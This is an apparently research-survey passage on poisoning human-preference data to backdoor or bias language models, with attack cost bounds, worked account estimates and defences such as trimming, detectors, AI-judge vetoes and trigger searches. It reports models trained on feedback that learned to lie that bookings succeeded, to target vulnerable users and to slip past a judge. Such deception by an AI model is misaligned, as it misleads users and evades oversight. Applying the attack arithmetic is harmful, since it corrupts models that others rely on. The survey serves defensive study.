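Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator who can flip labels but can't change the prompts or answers. They assume that the reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let $\theta_i$ be the probability that the label favours the first. With weights $w$, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when

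$$\sum_i \theta_i \Delta_i = \sum_i \sigma(w \cdot \Delta_i)\,\Delta_i$$

The labels appear only in the sum on the left. Two sets of labels that give the same sum therefore produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose whichever takes fewer flips. If $\theta^A$ stands for the labels in an attack that already works, the cheapest equivalent attack changes the original labels by amounts $\zeta_i$ that solve

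$$\min_{\zeta} \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \zeta_i \Delta_i = \sum_i (\theta^A_i - \theta_i)\Delta_i, \qquad 0 \le \theta_i + \zeta_i \le 1$$

Standard software can solve this kind of problem. To illustrate the problem, suppose courtesy is the only feature and the labels on five pairs all favour the first answer. The first answer is one point more courteous than the second in four of the pairs, and four points more courteous in the fifth. Flipping the fifth label alone lowers the sum by 4, as much as flipping the other four together.

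Kusaka and colleagues also derive limits on the cost. Let $\delta$ be the part of the planned label changes that actually affects the reward model (technically, their projection onto the space that the features span). The cost is at least

$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_i^2}{\max_i |\delta_i|}$$

In the courtesy example, $\delta$ is −0.2 for each of the first four pairs and −0.8 for the fifth. The formula gives 0.8 divided by 0.8, or one flip. The upper limit never exceeds the number of flips in the original attack. The number of flips can be reduced most when a dataset has far more pairs than the reward model has features, because many labels then carry overlapping information.

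The theory assumes that the attacker knows every label and every feature and can change a label by a fraction, which is realistic only if many people rate each pair. The main results also assume that the features stay fixed during training and that training reaches the exact optimum. An ordinary user has none of this knowledge, so the calculation is more useful to a developer who wants to know the worst that a well-informed insider could do.

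*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies label flipping in DPO. "Offline" means the developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance. Yang, Xu and Lai assume a simplified policy that computes an answer's probability from fixed features of the answer multiplied by adjustable weights.

Their method relies on the fact that an honest label and a flipped one push the model in opposite directions, with strengths that add up to 1 whatever the model predicts (0.27 and 0.73 in the example with the courteous and curt answers). In the simplified DPO setting, each flip therefore changes the slope of the loss by a fixed amount that the attacker can calculate before training begins.

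The attacker wants a set of flips that makes a chosen target policy the best solution. Let $g$ be the slope of the honest loss at that target. The flips have to cancel $g$, and since each one can contribute at most $2\beta$, the attacker needs

$$\text{number of flips} \ge \frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

where $\|g\|$ is the size of the slope. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a slope of size 20 (both invented), that is at least 100 flips.

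The same bound can help reconcile the evidence on the share of poisoned records with the evidence on their number, although Yang and colleagues don't use it that way. The loss is a sum over all records, so every honest record that contradicts the target policy can add to $g$. Suppose a service doubles its honest data. If the new records contradict the target as much as the old ones did, $g$ roughly doubles and the minimum rises from 100 flips to about 200, which is the same share of the data as before. If the new records concern unrelated features, $g$ hardly changes and the minimum stays near 100.

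A preference for longer answers belongs to the first case, because almost any honest comparison can affect it. A backdoor triggered by "marmalade" is closer to the second, since few honest users type the word, though honest labels on similar questions still weaken it somewhat.

Finding the best flips is harder than bounding their number, because the attacker has to find pairs whose effects add up to a particular total. In general this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Yang and colleagues offer two algorithms:

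- The first searches a regular grid of possible combinations for the point closest to the target. It penalizes solutions that would flip a label more than once or a negative number of times. Under certain conditions it finds the smallest possible set of flips.
- The second works within a fixed budget. It repeatedly picks the pair whose flip best matches the change still needed, and it works best when different pairs have clearly different effects.

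The researchers tested both algorithms on artificial data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The grid method worked only with a suitable penalty, and the budgeted method did much better when they reduced the overlap between pairs. Both algorithms assume that the attacker knows the dataset and the features, and that some successful set of flips exists. In a real language model, the features change during training, so the effect of a flip is not fixed.

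An attacker who adds new comparisons instead of flipping old ones may need a great many. Yang and colleagues cite *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* as showing that the number must grow in proportion to the existing dataset. Its theorems prove less than that. For RLHF on single answers, one of them guarantees that an attack can succeed with a number of added comparisons $m$ satisfying

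$$m \le \left\lceil \frac{\lambda \|w\|^2 + 2N\|w\|}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of existing comparisons, $w$ holds the weights of a reward that makes the target policy optimal, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. This limit does grow with $N$. But it is an upper limit, so it establishes that a large set is enough, not that a smaller one would fail. It is also very loose. With a million existing comparisons and weights of total length 1, it allows for more than seven million added ones.

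By contrast, the paper's lower limit on the amount of poisoned feedback needed to attack DPO falls as the honest dataset grows. It has the form $C - N$, where $N$ is the size of the honest dataset and $C$ grows with the distance between the target policy and the starting model. Once $N$ exceeds $C$, the limit is negative and no longer rules anything out. It therefore remains unproven that an attacker needs a large poisoned set.

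These results, too, assume simplified rewards and policies, full knowledge of the training setup, and an attacker who can write a pair of answers with any combination of features. They also assume the attacker wants to dictate the model's behaviour on every prompt. Someone who only wants to plant one false claim may need much less poisoned feedback.

### A service with a million ratings

Suppose an assistant's developer trains on one million ratings, and each hostile account can contribute ten without attracting attention (both invented figures).

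| What the attack needs | Hostile ratings | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of all ratings | 5,000 | 500 |
| 5% of all ratings | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| A fixed 1,000 ratings | 1,000 (0.1%) | 100 |

For a universal jailbreak backdoor installed through PPO, the evidence supports the 5% figure as a share of safety data, not of all ratings. If 40,000 of the million ratings concern harmful requests, the attacker needs 2,000 ratings, or 200 accounts. If the other 960,000 ratings also weaken the backdoor, the attacker may need closer to 5% of the full million, which is 50,000 ratings, or 5,000 accounts. Even 5,000 accounts might fail if the assistant refuses nearly every harmful request.

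**The same backdoor through DPO.** Ordinary accounts can't achieve the 0.5% figure, because doing so requires access to the full dataset. Sanderson and colleagues succeeded by poisoning a random 2% of comparisons, which would be 20,000 ratings here. If success depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the dataset, their 850 records would take only 85 accounts. The SFT results suggest that the number could be what matters, since DPO also trains directly on the attacker's records. But none of these DPO experiments held the number of poisoned records fixed while enlarging the honest dataset.

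The idea that an attacker needs a fixed number of votes, however many ratings there are in total, is best supported when the goal is to make the model prefer a false claim about a narrow subject that few other people rate. Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 votes, so 1,000 votes leaves a wide margin. But a million ratings is a hundred times more than they tested, and honest votes on the same subject would count against the attacker. Making the model state an invented fact unprompted would be much harder, and the 5,000 votes that achieved 16% would take 500 accounts.

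When an attack targets a habit that affects every answer, the share of feedback that is poisoned should matter, because honest ratings of all kinds bear on the habit. Wang and colleagues had to flip 3% of labels, which would be 30,000 ratings here. If half of the hostile votes match honest ones anyway, the attack would need about 60,000 votes from 6,000 accounts.

All these figures refer to ratings that reach training. If the developer trains on a random 50,000 of the million, an attacker who submits 1,000 ratings would get about 50 of them into the training set. To get 1,000 in, they would have to submit about 20,000, or 2% of all ratings. If the training set stays at 50,000 as users submit more ratings, the attacker would still need to supply 2% of them.

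If a developer keeps training the same model on new ratings, an attacker may also have to continue voting to maintain the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor faded almost completely over the next 100,000 clean examples, although the same kind of clean data had weakened it little when mixed with the poisoned examples.

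## Detecting and resisting poisoned feedback

The estimates above are for a developer who does nothing to stop the attack. A developer can control who rates what, remove suspicious records, change the training method or search the finished model for backdoors. Researchers have tested only some of these defences, and seldom against the attacks described so far.

### Separating the writer from the rater

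Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers, but they did not test this. They note that Anthropic had not tried it either, because a single annotator per prompt already gave good results.

With 5% of raters hostile, random assignment would leave them one in 20 of the triggered prompts, and a majority vote would lower that share further. If three random raters vote on each prompt, the hostile side wins only when at least two of the three are hostile, which has a probability of

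$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

The developer pays for this with three times as many ratings.

In a chat product, the developer could probably defeat the coin-flip attack by showing some users' conversations to an independent rater. Both "Wag is an animal from the jungle" and "Wag is a popular dog-walking app" follow the user's instructions, so an honest rater has no reason to favour the false sentence and might mark it down. But an independent rater can't stop attacks that use no false labels, such as Chen and colleagues' crafted PPO prompts.

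### Limiting each account

A developer can also limit how many ratings it accepts from each account, but a limit on the total does little against a narrow attack. Hillel and colleagues' attack with false headlines took 100 votes, which ten accounts could supply at ten votes each. The developer could instead group similar prompts and count only one vote per account in each group, so the same attack would take 100 accounts. The attacker could then vary the wording of the prompts enough to put them in separate groups. The rule would also hurt some honest users. For example, a nurse who asks about drug doses all day would lose most of their votes on the subject they know best.

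Annotation companies often track each worker's reliability by mixing in questions with known answers. This catches careless workers, but an attacker can answer those questions correctly and mislabel only the prompts that contain the trigger. The training experiments in the earlier sections don't model accounts, so they can't show how much this tracking would help.

### Searching safety data for harm

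Searching for harmful prompts can't reveal a jailbreak backdoor, because safety data consists largely of such prompts. Deleting everything the search flagged would also delete the data needed for safety training.

A better search would look for pairs in which the preferred answer is the more harmful one. But honest labels often look wrong too. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model disagreed with about 27% of the honest labels in its test data. If a developer used such a model to check 42,500 comparisons, 5% of them with flipped labels, it would flag about 1,550 of the 2,125 poisoned comparisons, along with almost 10,900 honest ones. Deleting every flagged comparison would discard more than a quarter of the honest data and cut the poisoning rate to about 2%, which is probably too little to corrupt PPO in their setting but still enough to corrupt the reward model. The developer would also need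 data known to be clean to train the model used for checking.

### Statistical detectors

Other detectors flag records that differ from the rest, whatever their content. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested several in *The Alignment Illusion*, a study of models that generate images. Their attack, BadReward, makes a model draw something the attacker has chosen when the prompt contains a trigger. For example, a request for fruit produces strawberries.

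The attacker submits pairs of images for honest people to compare. Each pair contains a poor picture and a good one with tiny pixel changes that make the reward model's image-reading component treat it as similar to a picture of strawberries. People choose the better-looking picture, so the reward model learns to reward strawberries. With 2% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded in up to 96.9% of generated images, depending on the model and the goal.

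Independent raters are no defence against this attack, because the labels reflect raters' real preferences. In a blind test with three annotators per pair, people preferred the altered image in 91.7% of 120 pairs and flagged only one pair as odd.

Duan and colleagues then tried six automatic detectors. Four turn the images into lists of numbers and look for unusual lists. Two of these are Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a list lies from the average, allowing for how the numbers normally vary together, and Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags a list if a few splits separate it from the others. The last two detectors use a clean reward model and flag pairs in which the preferred image scores low, or scores low compared with the rejected one.

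| Detector | Chance of ranking a poisoned pair as odder than a clean one | Poison caught when 1% of clean pairs are flagged | Poison caught when 5% of clean pairs are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Mahalanobis, preferred image | 80.8% | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Mahalanobis, difference between images | 52.9% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest, preferred image | 41.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
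| Isolation Forest, difference between images | 38.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward | 65.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Low reward compared with the rejected image | 67.0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Isolation Forest did worse than chance, which means that it tended to rate the poisoned pairs as less anomalous than the clean ones. Even the best result may overstate how well the detector recognizes poisoning, because the poisoned and clean images came from different image generators, and Duan and colleagues suspect that the detector partly relied on that difference.

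The best detector would also remove too few poisoned pairs. The clean dataset held about 44,900 pairs, so a 2% attack adds roughly 900. At the looser setting, the detector would delete about 214 poisoned pairs and 2,245 clean ones, leaving a poisoning rate of about 1.6%. When Duan and colleagues varied the rate for the strawberry attack, with the attacker controlling the labels, 1.5% was enough to shift the rewards strongly.

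Pixels in an image can be changed invisibly, but text has no close equivalent, so poisoned text may be easier to catch. However, Wan and colleagues' sentences about James Bond show that poisoned text, like poisoned images, can be correctly labelled.

### AI judges

People can't check millions of ratings by hand, so a developer might ask a language model whether each one is sensible. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) give a reason for caution in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took answers that users had complained about and had a model revise each one twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then saw the question and both revisions and chose the better one.

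The complaints helped both models correct their answers. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

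These percentages are rough. The judge could declare a tie, so it did not necessarily choose the worse answer in all the remaining cases. An AI model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's on real conversations. They agreed much better on answers where the researchers had inserted errors. On those answers, the judge preferred the corrected version in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one.

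Judges seem to struggle most with errors they couldn't fix on their own. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix without the complaint, and 72% of the time for errors it needed the complaint to fix.

The experiments contained no hostile feedback, so they don't measure how well a judge would detect an attack. But they suggest that a judge allowed to overrule users would be most likely to reject a correction when the user has information the judge lacks, which is when feedback is most valuable.

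### DPO with a limited number of flipped labels

If some poison gets past these checks, the training method can limit its effect. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proposed such a method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It relies on the same fact as their earlier attack on simplified DPO, where flipping a label changes the slope of the loss by an amount that is known before training. For pair $i$, the size of that change is

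$$s_i = \beta\,\|\psi(x_i,y_w) - \psi(x_i,y_l)\|$$

where $\psi$ is the list of features that describes an answer. The score is large when the two answers are very different. It stays the same if someone swaps the labels, so a developer can calculate it from data that may already contain poison.

The developer has to assume that the attacker flipped at most $K$ of the $N$ labels. The method, called Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, whether or not their labels look wrong, and minimizes the usual DPO loss over the set $G$ of remaining pairs:

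$$L_{\text{trim}} = \frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i \in G} L_{\text{DPO},i}$$

A softer version keeps every pair but gives the highest-scoring ones less weight. Either version can also penalize moving the policy's parameters away from their starting values.

The guarantee for Trim-K compares the slope of this loss with the slope that clean DPO would have on the full, honest dataset. Whichever $K$ labels the attacker flips, the two differ by at most

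$$B + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

where $\delta$ is the highest score among the remaining pairs and $B$ is the change caused by deleting honest data. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the attack can push the trained policy from the clean one, however long training lasts.

This does not prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. The paper shows that $B$ is at most $(K\delta + S)/N$, where $S$ is the sum of the $K$ highest scores. But with no defence, $K$ flips can change the slope by at most $S/N$, which is smaller. Trimming therefore has the better guarantee only if deleting the honest data does much less damage than the formula allows. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem does not rank the methods.

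They tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. The flips were random, concentrated on the pairs with the highest scores, or chosen with an attack that Yang and colleagues published in May, which steers the policy towards a particular target. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy and one trained with ordinary DPO on clean data, where lower is better.

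| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
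| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming deletes. Against the targeted attack, it was worse than no defence, because it deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with honest pairs that would have helped. The penalty alone reduced the distance under this attack from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only a little further, to 0.118.

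Noise-corrected DPO shows why a method for honest mistakes can fail against an attacker. It assumes that each label had the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and replaces the loss $\ell(z)$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $z$ measures how strongly the policy agrees with the label. If the errors really are random, this equals the clean loss on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it simplifies to $\ell(z) - 0.75z$, so every label gets an extra push in the direction it points. Random errors push in many directions and largely cancel out, and the extra push restores the strength of the honest signal. Targeted flips all help to push the policy the same way, and the correction makes that push stronger too. The result was the best score in the table for random flips and the worst for targeted ones.

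WDPO held up best against the targeted attack, apparently because it learns less from all labels, including correct ones. Its distance from the clean policy was about 0.1 in every condition, even without an attack.

The defences look less useful at realistic poisoning rates. In smaller experiments on three datasets, targeted flips of 5% of the labels moved ordinary DPO only 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean policy. Trimming with the penalty moved it 0.024 to 0.039, so the defence did more damage than the attack. It beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped at least 20% of the labels.

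Overestimating $K$ also distorts the policy. When Yang and colleagues set $K$ to 48,000 for data with no flips, trimming moved the policy by 0.018 and soft trimming moved it by 0.007.

The main experiments used a very simple policy, which learned how to weigh 384 fixed features of each answer, so the results may not hold for a full language model. The guarantee also covers only flipped labels in an existing dataset, not an attacker who adds new conversations, as an ordinary user would. None of the tests used a trigger, so a policy could stay close to the clean one on average and still contain a backdoor.

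### Feedback that arrives during training

In online RLHF, the developer keeps collecting ratings of the current model's answers instead of training on a fixed dataset, so a hostile rater can respond as the model changes. An earlier paper by Yang and colleagues, *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (2025), addresses this case with an algorithm that Duan and colleagues describe as provably robust to a bounded amount of hostile feedback. Like the guarantee for DPO, this one holds only up to a limit, and a company that lets anyone open an account will find it hard to know what limit to assume.

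Duan and colleagues doubt that robust training methods would stop BadReward, although they did not test any. They argue that although penalties can weaken the poisoned preference, the reward model still learns which image to prefer, and reinforcement learning then amplifies even a small difference in reward.

### Letting a judge veto users' ratings

Another option is to train on users' votes but let an outside judge veto those that reward bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users and another model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge.

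The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on the simulated votes. The users rewarded answers that were bad for them, though they were not trying to poison the training. In one task, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error. Users marked the model down for admitting this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage people's harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

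Williams and colleagues tried several kinds of veto. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each conversation was harmful, with or without written principles, or rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5. They then either discarded the vetoed conversations or trained on them as bad examples. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the judge often did not veto this. In the tasks about harmful habits and political opinions, the veto removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

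The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

A veto of this kind should block a deliberate attacker's votes for openly harmful answers, including those that Rando and Tramèr's attack rewards. It would probably allow votes for answers that mention an invented animal or favour a brand of printer, because those answers contain nothing harmful.

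### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model outputs a single number, so it is hard to tell why one answer scored higher than another. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for the reasons in the model's internal activity. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent that activity as a combination of a few features out of 16,384. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as refusing a harmful request.

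To find the features related to safety, the researchers compare how active each one is in the preferred and rejected answers of a safety dataset:

$$c_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the total activity of feature $i$ in the preferred answers, and $h_i^-$ is its total in the rejected ones. The constant $C$, the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features with the highest rating.

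Each comparison then gets its own score, which is high if the preferred answer shows more of the safe features and fewer of the unsafe ones than the rejected answer, after adjusting for length. The developer deletes the lowest-scoring comparisons and trains the reward model again. Shi and colleagues report that this improved results on a safety benchmark, though their two models had limited room to improve because they already scored 92.3% and 94.9%.

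If an attacker marked a harmful answer as preferred, that comparison should get a low score and be deleted. But the deletion experiments aimed to remove noisy labels from existing datasets, not a planted backdoor. The method also takes its features from a reward model already trained on the suspect data, and heavy poisoning could distort those features. A developer looking for false facts or brand promotion would need different features.

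The same scores can help an attacker who has access to the dataset. Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, and after only a few flips the reward model became much worse at judging safety, while its performance on ordinary chat barely changed.

### Searching for the trigger

If a developer suspects a jailbreak backdoor in a finished model, it can try to find the trigger. Rando and colleagues organized a contest on this in 2024, using five versions of LLaMA-2 7B, each with a different trigger. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. The organizers scored the answers with a clean reward model, averaged the scores for each model, and added up the five averages, so lower totals were better.

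| Text added to the prompts | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's triggers | −20.4 |
| Second-placed entrant's triggers | −29.7 |
| Winning team's triggers | −33.4 |
| The real triggers | −37.7 |

The winners' triggers had about 91% of the effect of the real ones. The second-placed entrant, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark. For one model, the winning team found a trigger that worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. Most of the 12 entries did much worse, and four did little or no better than adding no trigger.

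A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The top two entries both assumed that training on a trigger would change the numbers for the trigger's tokens more than most. All five models came from the same original, so the contestants could pick out the tokens whose numbers differed most between models. For four of the models, this narrowed the winning team's search from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62, which cut the number of possible five-token triggers from more than $10^{22}$ to less than a billion. The team then changed a candidate trigger one token at a time and kept each change that made the answers more harmful.

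A real developer would have less help than the contestants, who knew that every model had a universal trigger and roughly how long it could be. They also had a clean reward model to test their guesses and could compare each model with four related ones that had different triggers. The organizers used a poisoning rate of 25%, five times what Rando and Tramèr had needed. The organizers also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, which helped Mitka guess missing pieces such as "Global".

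A developer might be able to compare a suspect model with its own earlier versions, but ordinary training also changes the numbers for many tokens. The method would help little against a trigger with no fixed wording, such as the angry remarks that Dutta and colleagues used. A search for harmful answers would not find a backdoor that makes the model curt or makes it promote a brand.

Filters on a model's output have the same limitation. Duan and colleagues tested two on their poisoned image models. One filter, Q16, caught 149 of 159 images containing blood, but it rejected 75% of all the images in that test. Against the other five attacks, which added things like strawberries or eyeglasses, neither filter reduced the success rate by more than 3 percentage points.

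### Honest people with unusual opinions

Any filter for suspicious ratings will sometimes discard honest ones. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users rely on software that reads the screen aloud and vote against answers that contain tables, because tables are tedious to listen to. A hostile group of the same size could cast the same votes. If the developer discards ratings that contradict a large majority, it loses both groups' votes, and the assistant becomes worse for the people who had a good reason to complain.

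Because hostile ratings are rare, a filter can remove many honest ratings for each hostile one it catches. Suppose 1,000 of a million ratings are hostile, and a filter performs as well as the best detector in the BadReward study. It would catch 238 hostile ratings and flag about 50,000 honest ones, or about 210 for each hostile one caught. A filter that looks for unusual ratings would take most of these honest ratings from people with unusual needs or opinions, while random flagging would remove the same small share from every group.

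Even a sensible filter can have this effect. Before their experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model remove complaints that should not apply to every future user with the same question. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the complaints passed. The filter makes sense if the aim is one answer for everybody, but a model trained on the remaining complaints learns little about what smaller groups want.

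A developer can reduce the damage by having people review flagged ratings instead of deleting them automatically. But the reviewers need to be able to recognize a good objection. Someone who has never used a screen reader may see nothing wrong with a table, and a reviewer without medical training may side with the model against a nurse who has corrected a dose.

Rules based on how accounts behave are less likely to penalize opinions than rules based on which answers they prefer. If a hundred new accounts all vote on answers containing the same rare word within an hour, they deserve a closer look, whichever answers they favor. But a sincere campaign can look similar, and a patient attacker can spread the votes over months.
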